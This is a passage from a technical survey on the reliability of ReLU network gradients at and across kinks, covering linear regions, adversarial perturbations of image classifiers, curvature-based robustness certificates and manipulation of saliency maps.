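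To measure how common this is, Bertoin and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of weights for a network with 256 units per hidden layer. For each set, they went through MNIST and checked whether slopes 0 and 1 ever gave different gradients. The table compares their results with the bounds of Lee, Park and Aiken for four hidden layers. (Bertoin and colleagues give the number of hidden layers as three in their text and four in their table.)

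| Precision | Bound for one image | Bound for 60,000 images | Weight draws affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1.6% | above 100%, so no limit | 100% |
| 32 bits | 0.000024% | 1.4% | 40% |
| 64 bits | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ % | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ % | 0% |

When the gradients for a batch differed at 32 bits, the difference was typically 25 times as large as the gradient computed with slope 0. It is unclear how many batches were affected. Bertoin and colleagues report 0.0002 percent of batches, but they also report that 40 percent of weight draws had at least one affected batch. These figures are incompatible, because even if each of the 60,000 images were its own batch, the second figure would mean that at least 0.0007 percent of batches were affected.

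The measured 40 percent is far above the bound of 1.4 percent. Lee, Park and Aiken explain that this does not contradict their theorem because the theorem assumes no rounding errors. A pre-activation is the sum of hundreds of rounded products. Near 1, consecutive 32-bit numbers are about 0.0000001 apart, so a sum of terms of magnitude near 1 whose exact value is 0.00000001 can come out as exactly zero. Rounding therefore widens the kink from a point to a narrow band. The random draws also differ from the theorem's count, which weights every machine number equally even though machine numbers are much denser near zero.

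Even a very narrow band can matter, because a network computes so many pre-activations. Four layers of 256 units, run on 60,000 images, compute about 61 million pre-activations for each draw of the weights. If each has an independent one-in-120-million chance of being exactly zero, at least one will be zero in 40 percent of draws. That one-in-120-million chance is only about 36 times the one in 4.3 billion that the theorem allows for each pre-activation.

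The choice of slope also affected the trained networks. Bertoin and colleagues trained VGG11 on CIFAR-10 ten times at each of several slopes. With plain stochastic gradient descent and no batch normalisation, test accuracy fell when the slope was more than about 0.1 from zero. ResNet18 became almost impossible to train when the slope was more than 0.2 from zero, while a fully connected network on MNIST was less sensitive. Batch normalisation removed the effect for VGG11 but not for ResNet18, and Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, reduced it. The usual slope of 0 worked best. These experiments show that exact zeros are common enough to disturb training if the software assigns them a poor slope, but they did not test gradients with respect to the input.

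### From weights to inputs

Attacks and sensitivity analyses hold the weights fixed and differentiate with respect to the input. The theorems on PAP functions and conservative fields still apply, because they hold for any variable in a program. But the guarantee for networks with biases does not carry over. Consider

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x + b_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x + b_2)$$

with both biases equal to zero. As a function of $x$ this is just $x$, so its slope at zero is 1, but the software returns 0. Each unit has its own bias, as Lee, Park and Aiken require. Their theorem still holds, because the output has a kink in each bias and so has no derivative with respect to the weights and biases together. But someone who needs only the input gradient gets a wrong answer where a correct one exists. The answer is also outside the Clarke subdifferential with respect to $x$, which contains only 1, so the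 guarantee that Park and colleagues prove for a single example does not carry over either.

The bound on the share of bad weight settings also holds for input gradients if the image is chosen without regard to the weights. Its proof counts every setting at which any pre-activation is exactly zero. At all other settings, each ReLU has a derivative at the value it receives, so the ordinary chain rule gives the correct input gradient. For the network with 1,024 ReLUs and 32-bit weights, the software's input gradient at a given image is correct for all but at most one setting in 4.2 million, if we ignore rounding. The bound doesn't cover an attacker who chooses the input after seeing the weights, and a search for the worst perturbation tends to end at a kink.

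Counting images instead of weights gives a much weaker result. A pixel usually has 256 possible values. If a first-layer unit has a non-zero weight for that pixel, and the other pixels are fixed, at most one of these values puts the unit at its kink. So at most 1/256 of all images put a given unit at its kink. For a first layer of 256 units, adding these fractions gives an upper bound of 100 percent on the share of images that put at least one unit at its kink.

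These bounds do not cover max-pooling, because identical patches of an image can cause a kink in the input whatever the weights are.

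## Measurements of how far a ReLU network's gradient can be trusted

A perturbation can cross a kink without starting or ending on one. The network is then differentiable at both ends, and software computes both gradients correctly, but the gradient at the start no longer describes the network at the end. In practice this matters much more than landing exactly on a kink, because crossings are far more common.

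Two units are enough to show the problem:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = 2\max(0,\,x_1-x_2) - \max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1).$$

At (0.6, 0.5), both pre-activations are 0.1, the output is 0.1 and the gradient is (1, −3). The gradient predicts an output of −0.3 at (0.5, 0.6). But the first unit switches off halfway there, at (0.55, 0.55), and the output stays at −0.1 for the rest of the step. If the sign of the output decides the label, the gradient correctly predicts that the label will change, but it predicts twice the actual drop in output. A step of the same length in the opposite direction, to (0.7, 0.4), crosses no kink, so the predicted output of 0.5 is exact.

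### The distance to the nearest kink

Inside a linear region, every pre-activation $z$ is an affine function of the input, so it reaches zero on a hyperplane at distance $|z|/\|\nabla z\|_2$. The closest of these hyperplanes gives

$$\text{distance to the nearest kink} = \min_{\text{units}} \frac{|z|}{\|\nabla z\|_2}.$$

In the example, the gradients of the two pre-activations are (1, −1) and (1, 1). Both have length √2, so both kinks are at distance 0.1/√2 ≈ 0.071, and the step to (0.5, 0.6) is twice that long. If we instead measure a perturbation by its largest absolute entry, we divide by the sum of the gradient's absolute entries, and the distance is 0.1/2 = 0.05.

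For a unit in a deeper layer, the hyperplane matches the real kink only as long as no unit in an earlier layer switches. This doesn't affect the minimum, because no unit switches before the nearest hyperplane. But the network may stay linear beyond the distance the formula gives, because a unit can switch without affecting the output if every unit it feeds is off.

Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, use this formula to certify that the gradient is constant within a ball around an input. Computing $\nabla z$ for every unit takes the most computation. To do this, they fix each unit as on or off, which makes the network affine, and feed it an input of all zeros and then inputs with a single 1. Subtracting the first result from each of the others gives the derivative of every unit with respect to one pixel. A digit image with 784 pixels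 needs 785 inputs, which a graphics processor can handle in parallel.

### Training for larger linear regions

The same formula suggests a way to train networks whose gradients are stable over larger distances. Rewarding the minimum distance directly works poorly, because the reward depends on one unit at a time and can grow without limit. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola instead add a penalty to the usual loss:

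$$\lambda \cdot \text{average over units of}\ \Big[\|\nabla z\|_2^2 + C\max(0,\,1-|z|)\Big].$$

The second term pushes each pre-activation $z$ at least 1 away from zero. The distance to that unit's kink is then at least $1/\|\nabla z\|_2$, so the first term increases the distance by shrinking the gradient. The test network was a four-layer fully connected ReLU network that classifies handwritten digits.

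| Training | Test accuracy | Median distance to nearest kink | Largest distance | Regions containing the 10,000 test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.0006 | 0.0091 | 10,000 |
| With penalty, C = 0.25 | 98% | 0.0092 | 0.1070 | 9,986 |
| With penalty, C = 1 | 97% | 0.0297 | 0.4345 | 8,523 |

The penalty made the median distance 15 times as large with no loss of accuracy (to the nearest percent), and about 50 times as large with a loss of one percentage point. No two test images shared a linear region in the ordinary network, but in the last network some regions contained images of different but similar digits, such as a 1 and a 7.

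Even the enlarged regions are small compared with the perturbations used in attacks. Wu and Li attacked handwritten digits with perturbations of Euclidean size 0.5, which is hundreds of times the median distance in the ordinary network and larger than any distance in the table. A certificate of this kind therefore covers almost none of the perturbations that matter in adversarial analysis. It also doesn't establish robustness by itself, because a gradient can be constant over a wide region and still be large.

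The method also helped a recurrent network with leaky ReLU that identified speakers from recordings of Japanese vowels. Its median distance rose from 0.00006 to 0.0002 at equal accuracy, and to 0.0012 when accuracy was one percentage point lower. However, Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tuned the penalty on the test set in this experiment.

The benefit almost disappeared on a larger image classifier, an 18-layer ResNet trained on photographs of 256 kinds of object. The certified distance took too much computation to find for this network, so a genetic algorithm searched instead for the largest change in the gradient when every pixel could shift by up to 8/256 of its range. The penalty lowered the median change from 1,118 to 1,047, about 6 percent, and barely affected accuracy. Both medians may be too low, because the algorithm can miss the worst case.

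### Small regions with similar slopes

A tiny linear region is a problem only if the gradient changes much at its edge. In *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Wu (2020) examined networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 ReLUs, also trained on handwritten digits, and measured each region by the radius of the largest ball that fits inside it. Batch normalisation produced the smallest regions by this measure, and regions crossed by the boundary between two classes were usually narrower than regions containing test images. All the networks were between 97.5 and 98.3 percent accurate, so region size had little to do with accuracy. The gradients of neighbouring regions, which matter more for a linear prediction, were closely related, though slightly less so with batch normalisation.

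Counting regions can therefore misrepresent how nonlinear a network is. In *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022) followed straight lines through the input space of trained image classifiers and found every region the lines crossed. They also measured the area between the network's output along each line and a straight line joining its two end values. For ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 20 percent of the labels wrong, the number of regions kept growing as the networks got wider, but the area grew and then shrank, closely following the test error. The widest networks had more kinks than the medium-width ones but were closer to linear.

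The number of kinks near the data also changes during training. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2024) defines a measure of the density of kinks by adding a little random noise to the biases and averaging. A unit adds to the density at an input if its pre-activation there is close to zero, its gradient is large, and it can affect the output. The paper reproduces a finding by Humayun and colleagues that the number of regions near the training data drops late in training, as adversarial robustness improves. According to *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (2026), Humayun and colleagues saw the regions move away from the data towards the boundary between classes.

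Patel and Montúfar also prove that their density gives an upper bound on how much the output varies over the data. The bound must include other factors, because an affine function has no kinks but can be arbitrarily steep. The training objective also affects the linear regions. In a test on two-dimensional toy data, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) found the most regions in an ordinary classifier and the largest ones in a network trained by self-distillation, which learns without labels.

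### How far the linear prediction holds

A more direct test is to perturb an input by increasing amounts and find the size at which the network's response no longer matches the gradient's prediction. Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Local Is Local Enough?* for seven trained image encoders, networks that turn an image into a feature vector called an embedding. They moved each of 1,000 photographs in 2,048 random directions and compared the embedding's actual movement with the movement predicted by the Jacobian. Their "departure scale" is the smallest perturbation size at which the predicted average squared length of the movement is off by more than about 10 percent, or the average cosine between the actual and predicted movements falls below 0.9. They measure perturbations in grey levels, where one grey level is a root-mean-square change of 1 on the usual 0 to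 255 pixel scale.

The median departure scale ranged from 0.05 to 0.31 grey levels across encoders and was 0.15 for ResNet-50. Storing an image with 8 bits per colour channel causes rounding errors of about 0.29 grey levels. A common attack budget for such photographs lets every pixel change by up to 4 grey levels, which is more than 25 times the departure scale of ResNet-50.

Kinks cannot be the only reason, because most of these encoders have none. ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S/16 use GELU, which is smooth, but their departure scales, 0.12 and 0.16, are about the same as that of ResNet-50, which uses ReLU. Curvature limits how far the linear prediction holds in a smooth network, just as crossing kinks does in a ReLU network.

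Whether the Jacobian overestimates or underestimates how far the embeddings move depends on the direction of the perturbation. For random perturbations somewhat beyond the departure scale, the embeddings moved further than predicted, with a squared distance up to 1.3 times the prediction for ResNet-50 and up to 8 times for CLIP. In the direction where the Jacobian predicts the largest response, they moved much less than predicted, and at 1.17 grey levels the squared distance was at most 3.2 percent of the prediction. A sensitivity analysis based on the Jacobian can therefore underestimate the effect of moderate random noise and greatly overestimate the effect of the perturbation with the largest predicted response.

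Szymkowiak and colleagues also tested two published methods at the step sizes those methods use. ODIN, which detects unfamiliar images, changes each image by 0.357 grey levels to raise the classifier's confidence. Confidence moved in the predicted direction for at least 97.8 percent of images, but the median change was only 31 to 64 percent of the predicted size. In the two-unit example, the prediction similarly had the right sign but was wrong by a factor of two.

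The other method, an attack called DeepFool, treats the classifier as linear, steps just past the nearest predicted class boundary, and repeats if the label has not changed. One step would always be enough if the classifier were linear, but in four trained classifiers it was enough for only 8.5 to 39.4 percent of images, even though the median step was just 0.06 to 0.13 grey levels. DeepFool corrects for this by recomputing the gradient, and its final perturbations were typically within 0.6 percent of the shortest that would change the label in the same direction.

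*Neural Expansion* (2026) reported more favourable results for small networks. It measured how far a digit image could be perturbed before the cosine between an MLP's response and the linear prediction fell below 0.95. This distance was 0.2 to 0.4 before training. After training, it was about 0.4 in the most sensitive directions and 1.2 in the least sensitive. The test used 50 images, and ignoring errors in the size of the response made it easier to pass. Still, these distances are hundreds of times the median distance of 0.0006 to the nearest kink in the ordinary digit classifier of Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola. The comparison is rough because the networks differed, but it suggests that a linear prediction can hold across many kinks.

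### The gap in the loss

For an attack, the important quantity is often the loss. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure its departure from linearity by

$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta\cdot\nabla \ell(x)\big|,$$

the largest gap between the actual loss and the linear prediction when every pixel can change by up to ε. The loss under attack can exceed the original loss by at most $|\delta\cdot\nabla\ell(x)| + \gamma$. This follows from the triangle inequality and needs a derivative only at $x$, so it holds for a ReLU network too.

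They estimated the gap γ for a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, with ε equal to 8/255, during adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images. When the training attacks took only one or two gradient steps, the gap was around 10. A loss of 10 means that the network gives the true class a probability of about 0.00005, so the gradient was useless for estimating the worst-case loss. With four or more steps, the gap was around 0.1. Training against weak attacks had made the loss bend so sharply that those attacks failed, which is a form of gradient masking.

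Qin and colleagues then trained networks with γ as a penalty. The larger of these networks had 54.95 percent accuracy under a strong attack and 52.81 percent under their strongest one, while a comparable adversarially trained network fell from 55.26 to 49.79 percent.

This result seems to conflict with another finding by Szymkowiak and colleagues, who measured ResNet-50 networks after adversarial training of increasing strength. The departure scale stayed between 0.20 and 0.23 grey levels, while the average squared response that the Jacobian predicts fell by a factor of about 1,700. The likely explanation is that one result concerns absolute error and the other relative error. If a network hardly responds to a perturbation, the gap between prediction and response is small even when the prediction is wrong by a large percentage. Low absolute error is enough to bound the harm from an attack,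 but ranking pixels by their influence requires low relative error.

### How many units switch

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) certifies robustness by computing lower and upper bounds on each pre-activation over all perturbations within a given budget. We can also use such bounds to find which units could switch, because a unit can switch only if zero lies between its bounds.

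There can be many more such units than any one perturbation switches. In the two-unit example, suppose each input can change by up to 0.1. Both pre-activations then range from −0.1 to 0.3, so either unit can switch off, but no allowed perturbation switches off both. Switching off the first requires $x_2 > x_1$, and since $x_1$ is at least 0.5, the inputs then sum to more than 1, which keeps the second unit on.

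For networks with random weights we can estimate the number directly. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (2022) scales the weights so that each pre-activation in a layer of $m$ units is a normal random variable with variance 1. With probability at least $1-\gamma$, the share of units within $V$ of their kinks is then at most

$$V + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\gamma)}{2m}}.$$

For 10,000 units, $V = 0.05$ and 99 percent certainty, this is 6.5 percent.

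A given perturbation will not switch most of those units, because it moves many of them the wrong way or not far enough. If the perturbation is chosen without regard to a unit's weights, the probability that the unit switches is the angle between the original and perturbed inputs divided by 180 degrees. For a 784-pixel input and a perpendicular perturbation 1/√784 (3.6 percent) as long as the input, the angle is about 2 degrees and the probability is 1.1 percent. In a first layer of 1,024 units, about 12 would switch.

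### Why many small kinks can average out

In the two-unit example, the gradient changes from (1, −3) to (−1, −1) when the first unit switches. This change has length 2.8, almost as large as the original gradient's length of 3.2. In a wide network, each unit contributes far less to the gradient.

Take one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLUs with random input weights, each weight vector of length about 1, and give each unit an output weight of 1/100 or −1/100 at random. About half the units are on. Their contributions to the gradient point in nearly unrelated directions, so their squared lengths add up, and the gradient has length

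$$\sqrt{5000 \times 0.01^2} \approx 0.71.$$

Suppose a perturbation switches 100 units, and each switch changes the gradient by a vector of length 0.01. If all 100 vectors pointed the same way, the total change would have length 1, more than the gradient's own length. If they are unrelated, the total is about √100 × 0.01 = 0.1, or 14 percent of the gradient. The prediction's error is usually even smaller, because the units switch at different points along the perturbation and each switch affects the slope only from that point on.

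The argument holds only if there are many units, each contributes little, and their contributions are only weakly aligned. Training can break the last condition. Zhang and Wu found that the gradients of different units in their trained networks pointed in increasingly similar directions in deeper layers. Dropout and large learning rates strengthened this effect, while batch normalisation made the directions closer to perpendicular. When the directions are similar, the changes from many units switching on or off can add up instead of cancelling.

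### Theorems about random networks

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, make the averaging argument rigorous for deep networks with independent normally distributed weights and no biases. They start from an inequality for the error of the linear prediction:

$$|f(x+u) - f(x) - u\cdot\nabla f(x)| \;\le\; \|u\| \sup_{\|v\|\le\|u\|} \|\nabla f(x) - \nabla f(x+v)\|.$$

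A ReLU network's gradient at $x$ can be trusted even if it jumps at kinks, as long as its total change is much smaller than the gradient at $x$. This change can be written as a sum with one term per layer, each containing only that layer's switches. The part caused by abrupt jumps shrinks as the layers get wider. How well this works for a given layer depends largely on the narrowest layer before it.

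Near-linearity makes such networks easy to attack. In a space with $d$ dimensions, a random weight vector $w$ is almost perpendicular to any fixed input $x$, so $w\cdot x$ is about $1/\sqrt d$ of its largest possible value, $\|w\|\|x\|$. Moving $x$ a distance of about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ parallel to $w$ is therefore enough to change the sign of $w\cdot x$. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, that distance is about 2 percent of the image's norm. Bartlett and colleagues prove that for a random ReLU network of fixed depth, a step along the gradient of at most a constant times $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ changes the sign of the output with high probability.

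An earlier theorem, in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), required each layer to be much narrower than the one before. Bartlett and colleagues allow the widths to be any powers of one another, but only in the limit of very wide layers. With $\ell$ hidden layers, their proof assumes that the narrowest has at least $(C\ell\log d_{\max})^{240\ell}$ units, where $d_{\max}$ is the largest width and $C$ is a constant. For one hidden layer, a largest width of 1,000 and $C = 1$, that minimum is more than $10^{200}$ units. The exponent probably reflects the method of proof more than the behaviour of real networks, and later work removed the width condition for fully connected networks. But if depth grows fast enough with the input dimension, the output of a random network is almost constant, and no small perturbation changes its sign.

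*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) extends these results to CNNs. Daniely and Mehalel prove that a single gradient step changes the sign of a random CNN's output with probability at least 0.95. If most pixels are not close to zero, the step is again about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ long, which is essentially the shortest possible.

The proof combines three facts, each of which holds with high probability. The output is at most some constant $a$ in absolute value, the gradient at the input has length at least $C$, and within a distance of $2a/C$ the gradient changes by at most $C/3$. Following the gradient for that distance therefore changes the output by at least

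$$\frac{2a}{C}\cdot\frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4a}{3},$$

which is enough to take it past zero. A slightly longer argument replaces this continuous path with one step.

The theorem does not cover ReLU. It requires an activation σ that is C2, is zero at zero, has bounded first and second derivatives, and satisfies

$$\sigma'(r)^2 + \sigma'(-r)^2 \ge 2c^2$$

for every $r$ and some positive constant $c$. GELU and SiLU meet all four conditions, and so does softplus if we subtract ln 2 to make it zero at zero. Tanh fails the last one because it is flat at both ends, and ELU with α = 1 is not C2. ReLU satisfies the inequality wherever it has a derivative and fails only because of its kink. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would work for ReLU.

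Their other conditions are a fixed depth, a limit on how much the number of channels can grow between layers, and a minimum number of channels in every layer, including the input, proportional to the logarithm of the number of image positions. A typical classifier, which goes from three colour channels to 64 in its first layer, may not meet these conditions.

### From random weights to trained ones

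The theorems hold for almost every random network of a given kind, but they don't cover weights that training has changed. Measurements of trained networks describe only the particular networks and images sampled. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. Szymkowiak and colleagues provide some evidence on this question by measuring the same three architectures before and after training.

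| Network | Activation | Median departure scale, untrained (grey levels) | Trained (grey levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| ConvNeXt-T | GELU | 13.2 | 0.12 |
| ViT-S/16 | GELU | 6.9 | 0.16 |

For comparison with the theory, a perturbation of length $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ changes the pixels of a photograph with 150,528 inputs and a root-mean-square pixel value of 127 by about 0.33 grey levels. The untrained ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S/16 stay close to linear for 20 to 40 times that distance in random directions, as the theory suggests, although its theorems cover neither kind of network. The untrained ResNet-50 does not, possibly because of its depth. In a separate test on untrained ResNets with 8 to 218 layers, the departure scale was almost exactly inversely proportional to depth.

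Training shortens the range in all three networks, and most of the shortening happens early. In a ConvNeXt-T that Szymkowiak and colleagues trained themselves, the departure scale fell from 16.2 grey levels a third of the way through the first pass over the data to 1.4 at the end of that pass. The range also depends on what the network learns. A ResNet-18 with ReLU had a departure scale 2.5 times as large when trained on randomly shuffled labels as when trained on the true ones.

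The trained classifiers are therefore not nearly linear at the distance where adversarial perturbations exist according to the theory. But they are easier to attack than the theory requires. DeepFool's first steps were 0.06 to 0.13 grey levels long and produced a median of 66 to 94 percent of the predicted change in the difference between class scores. A rougher version of the near-linear explanation may still apply over such short distances.

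## Methods that need second derivatives

When a gradient predicts the effect of a perturbation badly, the standard remedy is to add a second-order term, which accounts for how the gradient changes along the way:

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x)\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta.$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives at $x$. This remedy does not help with a ReLU network, because the Hessian of the network's output with respect to its input is zero wherever it exists. Methods that need a nonzero Hessian therefore usually replace ReLU with a smooth approximation, so their results may not hold for the original network.

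### Why the Hessian is zero

A ReLU network's gradient is constant on each linear region, so its Hessian is zero there. Neither the gradient nor the Hessian exists where regions with different gradients meet.

A network's slope can change a great deal even if its Hessian is zero almost everywhere. For example, a ReLU network can approximate $x^2$ from 0 to 1 with straight lines between points on the curve spaced 0.01 apart in $x$. This network differs from $x^2$ by at most 0.000025, and its slope rises from 0.01 on the first piece to 1.99 on the last. But its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the joins, while the second derivative of $x^2$ is 2.

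First derivatives do not have this problem. Bolte and Pauwels showed that integrating the software's gradient along a path gives the exact change in the output. But integrating the second derivative of the network above gives a change in slope of 0, when the true change is 1.98. The slope changes only at the kinks, which a calculation at a single point cannot detect. The change does show up in the difference between the gradients at two points, because that difference includes the effect of every kink between them.

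### The loss has a Hessian that is not zero

The training loss is a curved function of the network's scores, so its Hessian is not zero even for a ReLU network. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *On Connections between Regularizations for Improving DNN Robustness*, work it out for two classes and the cross-entropy loss $L$. Let $p$ be the probability of the true class and $v$ the gradient of its score's lead over the other. Within a linear region,

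$$H = p(1-p)\,v v^{\top}.$$

We can calculate this Hessian entirely from $p$ and $v$, and it carries no information about nearby kinks. Penalising its size during training amounts to penalising the slope $\|v\|$, with a weight that depends on the network's confidence.

Guo and colleagues use the second-order formula for the loss to estimate the smallest perturbation that changes the label. They describe the result as a formal guarantee for piecewise linear networks, but it is not one, because it can overestimate the distance. Inside a linear region the lead is affine, so the exact distance is $\ln(p/(1-p))/\|v\|$. For $p = 0.9$ this is $2.20/\|v\|$, while their formula gives $2.67/\|v\|$. For $p = 0.99$ the two values are $4.6/\|v\|$ and $10.8/\|v\|$. The first-order formula applied to the scores is more accurate here than the second-order formula applied to the loss.

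### Replacing ReLU with softplus

The usual smooth replacement is softplus with a sharpness parameter β:

$$s_\beta(z) = \frac{\ln(1+e^{\beta z})}{\beta}.$$

The softplus function $\ln(1+e^{\beta z})/\beta$ exceeds ReLU by $\ln(1+e^{-\beta|z|})/\beta$. This gap is largest at $z = 0$, where it equals $\ln 2/\beta$. Softplus has slope $q = 1/(1+e^{-\beta z})$ and second derivative $\beta q(1-q)$. The second derivative is also largest at $z = 0$, where $q = 1/2$ and it equals $\beta/4$.

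| β | Largest gap from ReLU | Largest second derivative | Second derivative at z = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.069 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 0.0069 | 25 | 0.0045 |

A larger β keeps the network closer to the original but makes the bending sharper and confines it to a narrower band. At β = 100, a unit with a pre-activation of 0.1 has almost no second derivative, so most units again appear linear when derivatives are computed at a single point. A smaller β spreads the bending out but changes the function more. The gaps between the smoothed and original units can also add up. With 1,024 units whose output weights are all 1/32, a gap of 0.069 per unit could shift the output by up to 2.2.

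The same trade-off applies to other smooth approximations of ReLU. Suppose $g$ stays within $c$ of ReLU and its second derivative never exceeds $h$. Then $g(8c) + g(-8c) - 2g(0)$ is at least $8c - 4c = 4c$, but the bound on the second derivative makes it at most $h(8c)^2$. So $h$ must be at least $1/(16c)$. For a gap of 0.069, this lower bound is 0.9, while softplus with the same gap has a maximum second derivative of 2.5.

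### Certificates from a curvature bound

Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, certify robustness by limiting how fast the gradient can change, whereas earlier certificates limited the gradient itself. Let $f$ be the lead of the true class over a rival, and suppose that no eigenvalue of its Hessian exceeds $K$ in absolute value at any input. Then

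$$f(x+\delta) \ge f(x) - \|\nabla f(x)\|\,\|\delta\| - \tfrac{K}{2}\|\delta\|^2,$$

so the label cannot change while

$$\|\delta\| < \frac{\sqrt{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2 + 2Kf(x)} - \|\nabla f(x)\|}{K}.$$

Singla and Feizi obtain a certificate at least this large by minimising $\tfrac12\|x'-x\|^2 + \eta f(x')$ over all inputs $x'$. Since $f$ is zero on the boundary between the classes, the expression there equals half the squared distance from $x$. Its minimum over all inputs is therefore a lower bound on half the squared distance to the boundary. The expression's Hessian, $I + \eta H$, has no negative eigenvalues if $\eta$ is between 0 and $1/K$, so the problem is convex and easy to solve. The method picks the $\eta$ that gives the largest bound. If the solution lies on the boundary, it is the closest adversarial example and the certificate is exact.

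A function of one variable shows why ReLU is a problem for these methods. Let the lead be $f(x) = 2 - x - 3\max(0,\, x-0.1)$ and start at $x = 0$, where the lead is 2 and the slope is −1. The slope steepens to −4 at the kink at $x = 0.1$, and the lead reaches zero at $x = 0.575$. The table applies the formula above to this function and to versions with softplus.

| Activation | K | Certified distance | Actual distance |
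|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, β = 10 | 7.5 | 0.51 | 0.574 |
| Softplus, β = 100 | 75 | 0.22 | 0.575 |
| Softplus, β = 1000 | 750 | 0.07 | 0.575 |
| ReLU, using the Hessian where it exists | 0 | 2, which is false | 0.575 |

The Hessian of the ReLU version is zero at almost every point, but using $K = 0$ produces a false certificate. In the proof, $K$ must bound how much the gradient changes per unit of distance. The gradient jumps at a kink, so $K$ is infinite and the certified distance is zero. A certificate based on the steepest slope avoids this problem and gives a distance of 2/4 = 0.5 for the ReLU version.

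The certificate for β = 10 also holds for the ReLU version. Softplus is always larger than ReLU and is subtracted here, so smoothing never increases the lead. In general, a certificate for a smoothed network holds for the original only if it guarantees a lead above the largest possible difference between the two networks' leads. For one hidden layer whose units contribute to the lead with weights $a_i$, that difference is at most $(\ln 2/\beta)\sum|a_i|$.

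Singla and Feizi mostly avoid this question by training and certifying smooth networks. Their bound on $K$ for deep networks is proportional to the activation's largest second derivative, which for softplus is proportional to β. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, they find a quadratic function that is provably below the lead and certify that instead.

They also penalise the bound on $K$ during training. The table gives results on handwritten digits for perturbations of Euclidean size up to 1.58. CROWN-IBP is a rival training method that works with either activation. The last column gives the better result from two rival methods.

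| Layers | Curvature method, softplus: accuracy | Certified | CROWN-IBP, softplus: certified | Best rival, ReLU: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.68% | 69.79% | 42.36% | 44.96% |
| 3 | 97.43% | 57.78% | 42.14% | 44.74% |
| 4 | 95.60% | 53.19% | 41.34% | 44.66% |

The gain came from the curvature penalty, which requires a smooth activation. Softplus alone did not help, since CROWN-IBP did slightly worse with it than with ReLU. The penalty also helped sigmoid networks. Without it, the method certified 54.17 percent of test images at a radius of 0.5 for two-layer networks and none for three- or four-layer networks. With a small penalty and no adversarial training, it certified between 83 and 90 percent at all three depths. The advantage over ReLU was smaller on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, where the four-layer softplus network reached 49.6 percent and the best ReLU network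 48.08 percent.

With stronger penalties, the method found the provably closest adversarial example for 44.17 percent of digits on two-layer networks and 19.53 percent on four-layer networks. The bound on $K$ multiplies the norms of the weight matrices, so it tends to become loose in deeper networks. These experiments used only small, fully connected networks.

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2018) need the same kind of constant in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* for their guarantees against shifts in the data distribution. Their attacker maximises the loss minus a penalty that grows with the squared size of the perturbation. If the penalty outweighs the curvature of the loss, the problem is concave and gradient ascent can find the worst perturbation. Where a kink makes the slope jump up, no finite penalty is large enough to make the problem concave.

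### Manipulating saliency maps

A saliency map shows how much each pixel matters to a classifier's decision, often by the absolute value of the class score's derivative with respect to that pixel. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) looked for small perturbations that change the map without changing the predicted label. Changing such a map by gradient steps requires second derivatives of the class score, which are zero for a ReLU network. Ghorbani et al. therefore computed the steps on a copy of the network with softplus in place of ReLU, then tested the perturbed images on the original network.

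The attacks took 300 steps and limited the change to each pixel. One version lowered the importance of the pixels that had ranked highest, and another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible. On 512 photographs, both changed the maps of SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, far more than random noise did. But even when every pixel was randomly changed by 8, the original and new maps shared, on average, less than 30 percent of their 1,000 most important pixels. Random noise requires no gradient, so this instability comes from the ReLU network and not from the smoothing.

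Ghorbani and colleagues explain the instability by approximating the change in the gradient as $H\delta$, which can be large when an image has many pixels. For the ReLU network itself, this formula gives a change of zero. The formula describes the softplus copy, whereas the ReLU network's maps change because the perturbation crosses kinks. Ghorbani and colleagues also point out that the maps for the original and perturbed images are both correct, because each gives the network's sensitivity at its own image.

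*Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) uses a similar substitution, on the grounds that the Hessian of a class probability is zero for ReLU networks. That is true of the class scores but not of the probabilities, because softmax is nonlinear. With two classes, the substitution is still needed. Within a linear region, the gradient of the probability is always a multiple of the same vector, so moving the input can rescale the map but cannot shift importance from one pixel to another.

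Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, gave the attacker more control. They chose a target map, such as the map of a cat photograph, and perturbed a photograph of a dog until its map resembled the target. The attack minimises

$$\|h(x') - h^{t}\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x') - g(x)\|^2,$$

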